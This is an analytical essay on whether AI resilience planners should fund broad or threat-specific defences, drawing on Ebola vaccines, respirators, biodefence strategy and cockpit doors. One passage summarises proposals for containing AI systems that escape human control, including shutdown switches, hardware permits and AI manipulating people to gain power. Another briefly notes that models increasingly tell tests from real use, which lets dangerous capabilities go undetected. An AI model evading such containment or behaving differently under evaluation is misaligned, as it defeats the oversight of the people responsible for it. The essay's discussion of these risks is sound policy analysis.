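# Threat-agnostic and threat-specific defences in planning for AI resilience

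## What makes a defence broad or tailored

AI resilience planning prepares a society for harms that artificial intelligence may make easier to cause, such as engineered epidemics, cyberattacks and fraud with faked voices. Planners can fund two kinds of defence. A broad, or threat-agnostic, defence works even if nobody knows beforehand which attack is coming. A tailored, or threat-specific, defence counters an attack that somebody has named or forecast. Most real defences fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall matters a good deal in the argument over how to divide the money.

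The Ebola vaccine Ervebo is a highly tailored defence because it protects against just one of the several viruses that cause Ebola disease, Zaire ebolavirus (National Academies, *Does the current Ebola vaccine protect against every type of Ebola virus?*, 2026). The 2026 outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo comes from another, Bundibugyo virus. Ervebo's maker, Merck, had supplied more than 500,000 doses to a global stockpile over the previous five years (Tirrell, *DRC is no stranger to Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). By early September the outbreak had killed 2,911 people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) still advised against using Ervebo outside a research protocol (Nairametrics, *WHO rejects wide rollout of Ervebo Vaccine in deadly DR Congo Ebola*, 2026).

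The vaccine may give some protection against Bundibugyo. Tirrell describes a 2011 experiment in which three of four monkeys given a similar Zaire vaccine were protected when researchers exposed them to Bundibugyo virus. But perhaps a quarter of monkeys survive Bundibugyo without any vaccine, and Thomas Geisbert, one of the experimenters, guesses that the protection is about 50%. So a tailored defence can also help against a related threat, but nobody can count on that until somebody has tested it, and in this case the outbreak came before the testing.

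A respirator filter, by contrast, captures particles according to their shape, size and density, regardless of whether they are alive or infectious. Brosseau and Shaffer (2014) explain this in *Do We Need to Challenge Respirator Filters With Biological Aerosols?*, written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH can therefore certify a filter without using any pathogen. It tests filters under near-worst-case conditions, with particles near the size that gets through most easily, an airflow like that of someone doing heavy work, and no net electric charge on the particles, because charged particles are easier to catch. A filter that passes should catch a virus that does not exist yet, though passing does not ensure that the mask fits the wearer's face.

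How broad a defence is depends on how much the defender has to know about the attack for it to work, and every defence requires knowing something. With Ervebo, the defender has to know the species of virus, while with a respirator they only have to know that the harm will arrive as particles in the air.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, also defines threat-agnostic biodefence in terms of knowledge, as measures that apply whether or not anyone knows the pathogen or toxin in advance. Some writers use the term more loosely. Eisenkraft (2024), in *Threat Agnostic Approach to Epidemic Management Using Continuous Remote Patient Monitoring*, calls a technology threat-agnostic if it can counter multiple types of biological agent. This definition is too broad, because it includes a combined vaccine against five named viruses, which may still fail completely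 against a sixth.

### Three kinds of breadth

People who call a defence broad can mean any of three things, and a defence may have one and lack the others.

A defence is broad across variants if it still works when the attacker changes the details, for example by using a different virus or exploiting a different flaw in the same program. It is broad across skill levels if it works against experts as well as beginners. It is broad across hazards if it helps against problems as different as an epidemic and a cyberattack.

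A respirator is a broad defence against airborne disease, though it does nothing against hacking. It works across variants and levels of attacker skill because the filter stops a virus by the same physics whether it came from a stranger's cough or a state weapons laboratory. The certification test already uses nearly the hardest particle size to filter, so an attacker gains little by changing the size.

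The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists identity checks on customers among the measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. These checks are broad across variants, because a company that sells synthetic DNA can turn away a suspicious buyer whatever the buyer meant to build. They have little breadth across skill, because a state programme with its own synthesis equipment does not need to order from a supplier. Offline backups, which also appear in the report, have some breadth across hazards. They restore files after ransomware, a fire or a failed disk, but do not help if a thief copies the files and publishes them.

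Even breadth across variants has edges. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, worked through three near-worst-case airborne pathogens:

- For one that spreads fast between people, the study recommends respirators and air cleaning.
- For one that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, it adds an early-warning system, presumably because people don't put on masks against an outbreak they haven't noticed.
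- For one that multiplies and persists in the environment, its worked example turns to shelters with filtered air under positive pressure, and suits that enclose the whole body.

Every item in that list would work against an unidentified pathogen, but a planner who bought only the respirators would still be badly exposed in two of the three cases.

### Choke points

A defence can cover attacks that nobody has imagined if it sits at a choke point, a step that every attack of a given kind must pass through. *The Four Pillars*, a 2025 essay on catastrophic biological risk by a writer who posts as ASB, applies this argument to pathogens. There may be a vast number of possible engineered pathogens, but each has to enter a human body before it can hurt anyone. A pathogen that threatens whole populations also has to spread widely and do biological damage, which leaves something to detect. Redesigning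 a pathogen doesn't help an attacker unless the new version can get past the defence at the choke point.

In *Beyond the List*, Leiser, Hobbs and colleagues (2021) look for steps that different pathogens share inside the body. Pathogens that have little else in common still need to attach to cells and enter them, and many provoke or suppress the same immune responses. They propose measuring those responses to find patterns that predict illness without prior knowledge of the agent. This is more a research programme than a defence, and they expect it to take many years. They want it to add to the official lists of dangerous agents without replacing them.

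The choke-point argument works only if the defence holds against whatever arrives at the step and the step is unavoidable. It is easy to overstate how unavoidable a step is. Physics comes close to guaranteeing that every pathogen must enter the body, but not that it must enter through the lungs. ASB argues that breathing is the weakest link, since the lungs have a large surface, nobody can stop breathing for long, and food, water and skin are easier to protect. Those are good reasons to guard the airways first, but they leave the other entrances open. A respirator is therefore a somewhat less general defence than the slogan "every pathogen must get in" implies.

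Ordering DNA from a company is an even weaker choke point. Many attackers would do so because it is convenient, but one with enough skill and money can get DNA another way.

### From broad to tailored

Here are six defences in rough order, from the one that needs least knowledge of the attack to the one that needs most:

- **Respirators** need the harm to come as airborne particles.
- **Software in a memory-safe language**, which prevents a whole class of flaws in how programs read and write memory, needs the attack to depend on a flaw of that class.
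- **Metagenomic sequencing**, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for listed organisms, needs the pathogen to carry DNA or RNA and to be common enough in the sample to show up.
- **Vaccine platforms**, general methods of making vaccines, need the identity of the pathogen, but only once it has appeared.
- **Antibodies against a virus family** need the family: developers chose the pair in MBP134, an experimental Ebola treatment, to react across ebolaviruses, according to Infection Control Today (2026).
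- **Ervebo** needs the species.

The order in the middle of the line is debatable, and the platform fits the line least well. Before a warning, a platform is broad because the same method can work against many viruses, but it does not yet protect anyone. After the warning, it yields a tailored product. For a platform, then, when the defender gets the knowledge matters as much as how much the defender needs, which makes lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the threat's arrival, the important quantity to track.

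The Bundibugyo outbreak gives a rough idea of the interval. In May 2026, experts convened by WHO estimated that one retargeted vaccine might be ready for an efficacy trial in 2–3 months and another in 7–9, according to allAfrica's *Experts Convened By WHO Advise On Candidate Treatments and Vaccines for Ebola*. It was November before WHO's expert groups recommended adding two vaccines to the outbreak's ongoing trial, the first designed for Bundibugyo to reach that stage in any outbreak, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026).

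### Deep uncertainty

If planners knew the odds, choosing among these defences would be arithmetic. Suppose they could list every possible attack $i$, agree on its probability $p_i$, and agree on the loss $L(d,i)$ that follows when defence $d$ is in place. They would then pick the $d$ that makes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(d,i)$$

as small as possible. This is ordinary risk, and a car insurer deals with it every day.

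Under deep uncertainty, planners cannot calculate that sum. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or do not agree on at least one of three things. The first is how the system works, which here means what a given attack would do once a given defence is in place. The second is the probabilities. The third is how to value the outcomes, for instance how to weigh a small chance of a very large catastrophe against frequent smaller losses.

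The choice between a broad and a tailored defence can depend on how probable the forecast attack is. Suppose that all possible attacks would do equal damage, and that two defences have the same price. The broad one cuts the damage by 40% whichever attack comes, while the tailored one cuts it by 90% if the forecast attack comes and not at all otherwise. The tailored defence is the better buy if the forecast has a probability above 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. A planner who puts the probability at 60% would therefore buy the tailored defence, while a colleague who puts it at 20% would buy the broad one. If the attack has never happened, there may be no record to settle their disagreement.

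The list of attacks may also be incomplete, which is worse than having the wrong numbers on it. Scientists had warned about coronaviruses with pandemic potential before 2020, but *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures* points out that SARS-CoV-2 itself was on none of the official threat lists. The warnings identified the family of virus but not the species. That might have been enough for a defence that only requires knowing the family, but it would not be enough for a vaccine like Ervebo.

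### What AI changes for the planner

AI may widen the range of attacks a planner has to consider. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now find previously unknown software flaws. This ability can help defenders patch flaws or attackers exploit them, and the report leaves open which side gains more.

AI may also raise the skill of weak attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help, but some defences work mainly because most people who want to do harm lack the skill, and those defences would lose value if AI made them more skilled. That does not clearly favour broad defences in every case, because a novice following a model's instructions might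 choose a known pathogen, against which a stockpiled countermeasure may work well.

Short warning time most affects defences that still have to be finished when a threat appears. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) worry that rapid AI development could raise challenges faster than institutions can put solutions in place. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. AI might also shorten the time needed to finish a defence, by speeding up research on medical countermeasures, but it is not yet known which effect will be larger.

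### Resilience and the budget

The broader aim of all this spending is resilience. Bengio and colleagues define it by four things that a society can do when harm threatens or strikes: resist it, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. To resist is to make a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, as screening of DNA orders might. To absorb is to keep critical functions going while it happens, and quarantine or the automatic isolation of infected computers can serve there. Recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation leaves the system less vulnerable next time. (Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt.)

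Each of these headings includes both broad and tailored defences. A medical stockpile for recovery, for example, can hold ventilators, which help patients with many lung diseases, and vaccines that each work against only one. Planners therefore can't decide which to buy just from knowing that their country needs to recover well, and they have too little evidence so far to settle the choice. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context, and observe that targeted measures are difficult to design without a clear view of which risks are most likely or most consequential.

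Planners who disagree about which attacks AI will make likely must still divide a fixed budget between broad and tailored defences. They can buy broad defences first, on the ground that no list of threats will ever be complete and a choke point covers the attacks missing from the list. They can instead tailor first, by working out how the most worrying attacks would unfold and paying for whatever blocks them most effectively. A third option is to build general capacity, such as laboratories, factories and vaccine platforms, and tailor it when a warning comes, which works only if the warning comes early enough.

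## The case for building broad defences first

*The Four Pillars*, an essay on biosecurity, makes the fullest argument for building broad defences first. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who posts as ASB, published it on 2 October 2025 and later restated the argument in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*. He heads the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy.

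Parts of it had been proposed earlier. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt called for systems that reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested in 2020 that the wealth created by advanced AI could one day pay for sealing whole cities as well as a top-security laboratory. Snyder-Beattie adds that existing equipment may be good enough, in which case nobody has to wait for that wealth.

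His argument runs roughly like this:

1. No list of threats is complete against a creative adversary, who can choose something that isn't on it or alter something that is.
2. A pathogen has to enter a human body to harm it, and there are only a few ways in.
3. A barrier across those entrances works without any forecast of which pathogen will come.
4. Barriers have to be in place before the attack, whereas medicine for a particular pathogen can wait until scientists know what the pathogen is.
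5. So planners should buy the barriers first.

People who repeat the argument often leave out the point about timing. Without that point, the argument shows that barriers are useful but not that they should be built first.

### Why lists fail

Snyder-Beattie's main example of a threat that most lists would have missed is mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that immune systems might then fail to recognise it or break it down. It could feed on the few nutrients in blood that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Because animals and plants share the weakness, it might also persist in soil and dust, and people could then catch it from their surroundings as well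 as from each other.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. If somebody released one, Snyder-Beattie thinks the chance of catastrophe would be more than 10% but probably not more than 80%. He estimates that the whole US output of antibiotics, including what farms use, would cover only about a tenth of the US population, who would have to take them every day for life.

Even when a threat is on the list, an adversary can modify it to defeat the defences built for it. The Soviet weapons programme engineered plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics and tried to combine smallpox with Ebola. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that adversaries can now use computers to design agents that evade surveillance and defeat stockpiled drugs.

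Tailored defences can also cost far more than the attacks they counter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States bought over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for more than $1 billion. A researcher later synthesised horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie points out that even if a smallpox attacker had to spend ten times that, the defender would have spent a thousand times as much as the attacker, and the vaccine would not work against an unrelated virus.

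This is a good case that lists are incomplete. It is a weaker case that they are a bad buy, because a list with gaps may still contain the attacks that are most likely to happen. Snyder-Beattie's answer is that a determined adversary would simply switch to something else. That seems right for a state programme, and much less clear for a small group that can barely produce one known pathogen. Yet according to *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 post about a training programme in the field, he now attributes most of the risk from engineered pandemics to non-state actors, because AI closes their gap in ability fastest. So a lot depends on whether AI gives such groups one recipe or the skill to change recipes. (He accepts that lists work well against natural disease.)

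The response to mirror bacteria also shows what a defence against one named threat can achieve. Once scientists recognised the danger, most of those who had hoped to build such an organism helped to establish a taboo against it. Snyder-Beattie guesses that this reduced the risk of human extinction from mirror bacteria from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. These are one person's guesses, but they imply a very large gain from a measure that works against only one forecast threat. He treats mirror bacteria as a rare exception to his rule against countering threats one at a time.

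### Why he trusts barriers

Snyder-Beattie uses a thought experiment to explain why the defender can win. If one person is in a box, and an attacker and a defender can each release any biological or chemical agent into it, the attacker probably wins. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender may lose that person but can protect the other nine by building a wall, which no pathogen can get through.

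Walls and filters only help against attacks on human bodies. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* assigns more than 95% of existential biological risk to such attacks, less than 5% to attacks on crops and less than 1% to attacks on the habitability of the planet. It gives reasons for the low figures, including that crop diseases tend to spread slowly and that oxygen would last over a thousand years if all photosynthesis stopped. But the figures are judgements, and if the one for crops is badly wrong, people protected by respirators could still starve.

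### The four pillars and their targets

The plan has four parts, and *The Four Pillars* sets targets for three of them.

| Pillar | Target | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Personal protective equipment, chiefly reusable respirators | Most of the world's critical workers have a respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for the United States |
| Biohardening, which means keeping buildings free of pathogens with filters, ultraviolet light or disinfectants | Randomly chosen people could retrofit a building within two weeks and cut exposure 1,000- to 100,000-fold | $5–10 million a year |
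| Detection | People recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of the world | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | None | None |

Snyder-Beattie thinks that widespread protection under the first three might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. That is roughly consistent with the items in the table, which total about $750 million over the period. But the largest item is 30 million respirators for one country, the United States. At the same cost per head, respirators for critical workers worldwide would cost about $12 billion, so the budget would cover American workers and only some of those elsewhere.

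With fifteen months to go, no public evidence suggests that any of the three targets is close to being met. In 2023 and 2024, before the essay appeared, US government departments bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators, or 9% of the American target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the number of essential workers higher, at about 50 million. The national stockpile of disposable masks in 2022 would have lasted them barely ten days.

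Much of the current work is still persuasion or research. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes funding for lobbying, not respirators. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to get one government to commit to a stockpile. If that campaign started now, it would miss the deadline. On biohardening, *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, by Coefficient Giving's team, lists a post that argues only that improvising a high-grade shelter may be possible.

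There are also very few people doing the work. The fellowship's organisers cite an estimate of about 160 people working full-time on existential biological risk, and think fewer than 30 of them may work on these layered defences. They expect supplying respirators to a country's critical workers to take months and fitting air filtration to take years. A government could still meet the respirator target by placing one very large order, but fitting the air filtration in time looks much harder.

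### Who has taken up the argument

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, is the richest institution to adopt the view. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, a 2026 statement of the Foundation's plans, commits it to "prioritize pathogen-agnostic biosecurity solutions". His reason is that people could misuse advanced AI to create a wide range of biological threats, which is close to Snyder-Beattie's first premise.

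The Foundation's planned spending is large, but it is unclear from the totals how much will go to broad biodefence. The Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research combined in the years ahead. The biosecurity plans include protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, but also medical countermeasures and tighter control over dangerous materials.

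US laboratory work supports the premise about lists more than the conclusion about spending. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) want to determine whether an unknown agent is harmful, and how harmful, before identifying it. They have held workshops on the idea with the National Defense University, which trains US military and civilian officials, but they are proposing research rather than a stockpile.

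In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different danger, AI systems that escape human control. He wants containment to remain possible however capable an AI system becomes, and argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Robots could be built to stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renewed a cryptographic permit, which the hardware would check so that no software could override it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack can bypass.

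Gruetzemacher says that to know containment will remain possible, experts need an exhaustive list of the assumptions it rests on. Snyder-Beattie distrusts exhaustive lists of threats, and this is the same kind of list, but of defences. It may be easier to complete, because defenders know their own infrastructure better than they know what an attacker might try, but one missing item could still let the AI through.

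A funder can accept the argument for barriers and still spend most of its money on prevention. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that prevention, such as better screening of DNA orders, is "Plan A" and takes most of his programme's budget. He argues that barriers should come first among the defences built in case prevention fails.

### Where the premises weaken

The choke-point premise is strong for airborne disease that spreads from person to person, because both people can wear respirators. The pathogen then has to pass through two filters, and a hundredfold reduction at each gives a ten-thousandfold reduction overall. Mirror bacteria, Snyder-Beattie's best example of a threat missing from the lists, are one of the hardest tests for the barriers. If they blow in from the soil, only the person breathing them in has a filter, and he is less confident that a hundredfold reduction would be enough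 outdoors.

A barrier also works only if people use it. Snyder-Beattie thinks COVID-19 killed large numbers of people but was perhaps not deadly enough to make them do whatever it took to stop it. He expects much better compliance if infection meant certain death. He may well be right, but then the plan works best in the rarest cases. He cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, that there is an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. His own estimate for a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival is 1–3%. A planner who cares mainly about the more likely event has less reason to put respirators first.

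Software attacks have fewer steps that an attacker cannot avoid. If a program has no memory flaws, the attacker can still steal a password or exploit a mistake in the program's logic. Engineers can create such a step, as Gruetzemacher's robot permits would, but it would be unavoidable by design rather than by physics, so the protection fails wherever a manufacturer leaves the permit out. Gruetzemacher expects many of his measures to have limited effect unless countries adopt them widely.

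The case for broad defences is weakest for persuasion. Persuasion works through people understanding a message, and they cannot block everything that might convince them and still deal with the world. Gruetzemacher wants to close off the reliable routes to power so that an AI has to use uncertain ones, such as manipulating people. His main remedy for the remaining routes is to regulate technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as equipment for engineering organisms. This defends against a later step in the attack but not against the persuasion itself.

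### Buying time for medicine

The last pillar of Snyder-Beattie's plan, medicine for a pathogen that has already appeared, is tailored to a specific threat, which is the most obvious objection to calling the plan broad. He doesn't dispute this. He calls it "basically a plan to buy time" and expects medicine to eventually get the world out of a really bad outbreak. Respirators and clean buildings would keep power, water and laboratories running while scientists developed that medicine.

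The reply explains why barriers come first, but it also implies that they must work very well. If infections double every three days, as *The Four Pillars* assumes in its simple model of an outbreak, going from 0.1% of the population to 50% takes about nine doublings, or 27 days. Barriers that halved the speed of growth would extend this to 54 days, which is still less than the two to three months that experts estimated for getting the faster Bundibugyo vaccine ready for a trial. To leave enough time for a vaccine, barriers would have to come close to stopping the spread, which the plan aims to do with critical workers in respirators and everyone else at home.

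The case for broad defences also assumes that medicine can eventually catch up. Snyder-Beattie suspects it can, though he calls this a hunch. He reasons that anything that copies itself needs complex machinery, and that a simpler molecule that factories can mass-produce should be able to disrupt it. If he is wrong, or if nobody has kept the laboratories and factories ready, people could have to live behind the barriers for a very long time.

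## The case for tailoring defences to forecast threats

A defence built for one attack usually stops more of that attack per dollar than a defence built for many, because its designers can leave out everything that isn't needed to stop it. Planners who put tailored defences first would therefore start with the attacks that worry them most and ask what would stop each one, much as military planners have often sized their forces to fight a specific enemy. They accept that the money is wasted if forecasters predict the wrong attack.

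Tailored defences are also easier to evaluate. Engineers can test whether a cockpit door resists gunfire, and airlines can count hijackings before and after fitting it. Nobody has a comparable test for the resilience of a whole country. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI risks and its ability to cope and adapt. To choose the indicators, the researchers had to choose threats, and they picked cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. When they tried the method on Australia, they struggled to judge whether the country was resilient enough because they had no defined standard to compare it with. But NIOSH tests respirator filters precisely, even though they are a broad defence, so any defence with one clear job may be easier to evaluate, whether or not it is tailored.

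A more basic argument is that every defence depends on a threat model. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that resilience is always resilience to something. Even respirators protect only against airborne harms, and Snyder-Beattie's plan assumes that little of the risk comes from attacks on crops. If planners write down these assumptions, others can check them.

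Yet Simons and colleagues also think that resilience suits messy problems because nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. Both claims can be true, since a planner may know roughly what kind of harm to expect without knowing all the ways to cause it. The argument therefore shows that even broad defences rest on some assumptions, but not how much a planner should assume.

### From a capability to a harm

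Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for tailoring defences to AI threats, which traces the path from an AI capability to the damage it does in five steps. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads to other people, and one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the attempt works, it causes an initial harm, such as a criminal getting into an arms manufacturer's files. The wider impact follows, perhaps a foreign state buying the files from the criminal and using them to build a weapon.

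Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by limiting what AI systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI becomes cheaper to develop, so they focus on the last three steps. At those steps, a planner can try to avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage that follows.

One of their examples is cyberterrorism. It starts with AI systems that quickly find and exploit flaws in software. Once these systems are widely available, a small terrorist group could use one to attack critical infrastructure, and it might be more willing to do so than a state because it has less fear of retaliation. The harm itself has precedents, since state-level attackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. Applied to a power grid, the method gives something like this:

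| Step | What happens | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A terrorist group attacks the grid with the help of AI | *Avoid:* international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists; better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down or suffers lasting damage | *Defend:* AI tools that find and patch flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Impact | Hospitals and communications fail, and people die | *Remedy:* backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

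Measures lower in the table tend to be broader. An agreement to prosecute cyberterrorists helps only against cyberterrorists, while a hospital's backup generator works whether terrorists or a storm cut the power. A planner who starts from one narrow threat may therefore buy a broad defence, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

The method produces options but doesn't rank them. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely their example threats are or how good the measures would be. A planner still needs to find out what each measure costs and how much harm it prevents.

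Some advocates of tailored defences want society to continually identify and forecast risks, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure the results. DARPA and ARPA-H, US government agencies that fund military and health research, did something like this when they funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. The process can also be very slow, as with smoking, where society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm.

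Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle. Each pass through the cycle produces responses to particular threats, but the same forecasters, researchers and agencies could work on power grids one year and election manipulation the next, so resilience in this sense is not tailored to any one threat.

### Capability thresholds as a list of threats

The cycle has to start from some threats, and AI developers have already written some down. Several developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Gandhi and colleagues chose their two risks partly because these thresholds already covered them.

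Thresholds can also give planners a warning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites two such warnings from that year. OpenAI reported that its models were close to its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic said that its next model might well need stricter safeguards, which it then activated. Planners outside these companies could start building a defence when they see such an announcement. The policy researcher Helen Toner, who wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, wants society to use what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

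A threshold is usually too vague to build a defence against, so somebody has to narrow it down. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer might go from a broad category, such as cyber offence, to one specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. The developer then estimates three things:

- how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without the AI;
- how much time novices would be willing to spend;
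- how much time the safeguards would add.

Together these give an estimate of how much harm the AI adds. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues designed the method for safeguards on an AI product, but a planner could do a similar calculation for any defence that slows an attack.

Thresholds, however, cover only what developers have decided to measure. Simons and colleagues worry about risks from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They note that groups of agents may behave unpredictably even when people understand each agent well. The two categories that Gandhi and colleagues used did not include these risks. A planner who took threats only from a list of cyber, chemical and biological thresholds would have no defence against such behaviour, even if every forecast on the list were accurate.

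### Cockpit doors

Reinforced cockpit doors show how well a tailored defence can work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration required operators of more than 6,000 planes to install doors that resist forced entry and small-arms fire. A door typically cost $30,000 to $50,000 to buy and fit.

Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), compared the doors with air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. For each measure they calculated

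$$\text{cost per life saved}=\frac{\text{annual cost}}{\text{share of risk removed}\times\text{annual deaths without new security}}$$

They assumed that without new security the United States would suffer a repeat of the 2001 attacks every ten years, an average of 300 deaths a year, and that checks before boarding remove half of this risk. They divided the other half among three defences on the plane: the door, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals. Because they had no evidence of which works best, they gave each an equal share, or one sixth of the original risk.

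The doors therefore save 50 lives a year at a cost of $40 million, or $800,000 per life. Stewart and Mueller assumed that air marshals would be on only 10% of the flights that hijackers chose, so the marshals save 5 lives a year at a cost of $900 million, or $180 million per life. US regulators typically accept costs of $1–10 million per life saved, so the doors easily meet their standard and the marshals fall far short of it.

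These inputs are mostly judgements, but the result holds even if they contain large errors. The doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they removed only 1.33% of the risk, or if the other assumptions held and a repeat of the 2001 attacks happened only once in 125 years. Air marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if no other measure worked. In a later article in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, Stewart and Mueller again found that air marshals were not worth the money.

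This shows that two defences against the same threat can differ more than two hundredfold in value, so planners gain a lot by working out how the attack would unfold. A hijacker who wants to fly the plane has to get into the cockpit, and the door is in the way on every flight. The comparison doesn't show that tailored defences beat broad ones, because doors and marshals both serve mainly to prevent another attack like that of September 2001. Resistance by passengers, the broadest of the three defences on the plane, may also be the best value, because it costs nothing. It helped to stop a man with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and a cockpit door is little use against that kind of attack.

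The doors created a risk that nobody had fully considered. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up what sounded like violent blows on the door, according to the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash. The door held, and all 150 people on board died (Fortune, 2016). FlightGlobal reported that an apparently similar crash had happened about 16 months earlier.

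The BEA found that the people who required the doors had assumed that any threat would come from outside the cockpit. It considered changes such as fitting a fingerprint lock that the crew could open in an emergency, or moving the door so that pilots could reach a lavatory without leaving the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken security or add cost for little benefit, and it still considered hijackers the greater danger. European regulators recommended keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times, but the BEA noted that pilots had killed themselves by crashing their planes even with a second pilot beside them.

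Stewart and Mueller expect the doors to save about 150 lives every three years in the United States alone, as many as were lost here, so their figures support leaving the doors as they are. But a tailored defence with a mistaken threat model can cause harm, as this one did by keeping out the person on board who was best placed to save the plane.

### Attackers who change route

The main objection to tailored defences is attacker substitution. Snyder-Beattie expects a determined adversary to switch to another method of attack. For example, a terrorist who can't get through the cockpit door might try to bring a bomb on board instead.

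Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has two routes, which succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. The defender pays for a tailored defence that cuts the first to 0.1. If the attacker keeps using the first route, the chance of success falls by 0.5. But an attacker who adapts will switch to the second route and succeed with probability

$$\max(0.1,\,0.5)=0.5.$$

The defender has paid for a reduction of 0.5 and got a reduction of 0.1.

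A tailored defence gives its full benefit when the hazard doesn't adapt to get around it, as with car crashes and seatbelts. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post explaining the work of Bernardi and colleagues, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and speed limits all helped. Stewart and Mueller list the cost of a 1984 US rule on seatbelts and airbags as only about $100,000 per life saved, in 1995 dollars.

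Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how to divide a limited budget between sites that need protection. They found that a planner should concentrate the money where it achieves most if the threat is random, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic. The same holds in the invented example, where cutting the second route to 0.1 as well would reduce the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 0.1, four times the reduction from the first defence. Tailored defences can therefore work against an adaptive attacker if there are few enough routes to close them all.

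Real attackers do seem to switch methods. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and one economist estimated that without the new screening and a higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976 than the 11 that happened. Enders and Sandler (1993), who studied international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch as one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents. Such a switch can still reduce harm, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of an airliner.

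The best reply is that some routes take more resources and skill than others, so closing the easiest one stops attackers who can't use the rest. Suppose half of the attackers in the example can use only the first route. Their chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while the more skilled half switch to another route and succeed with probability 0.5. The average chance of success therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

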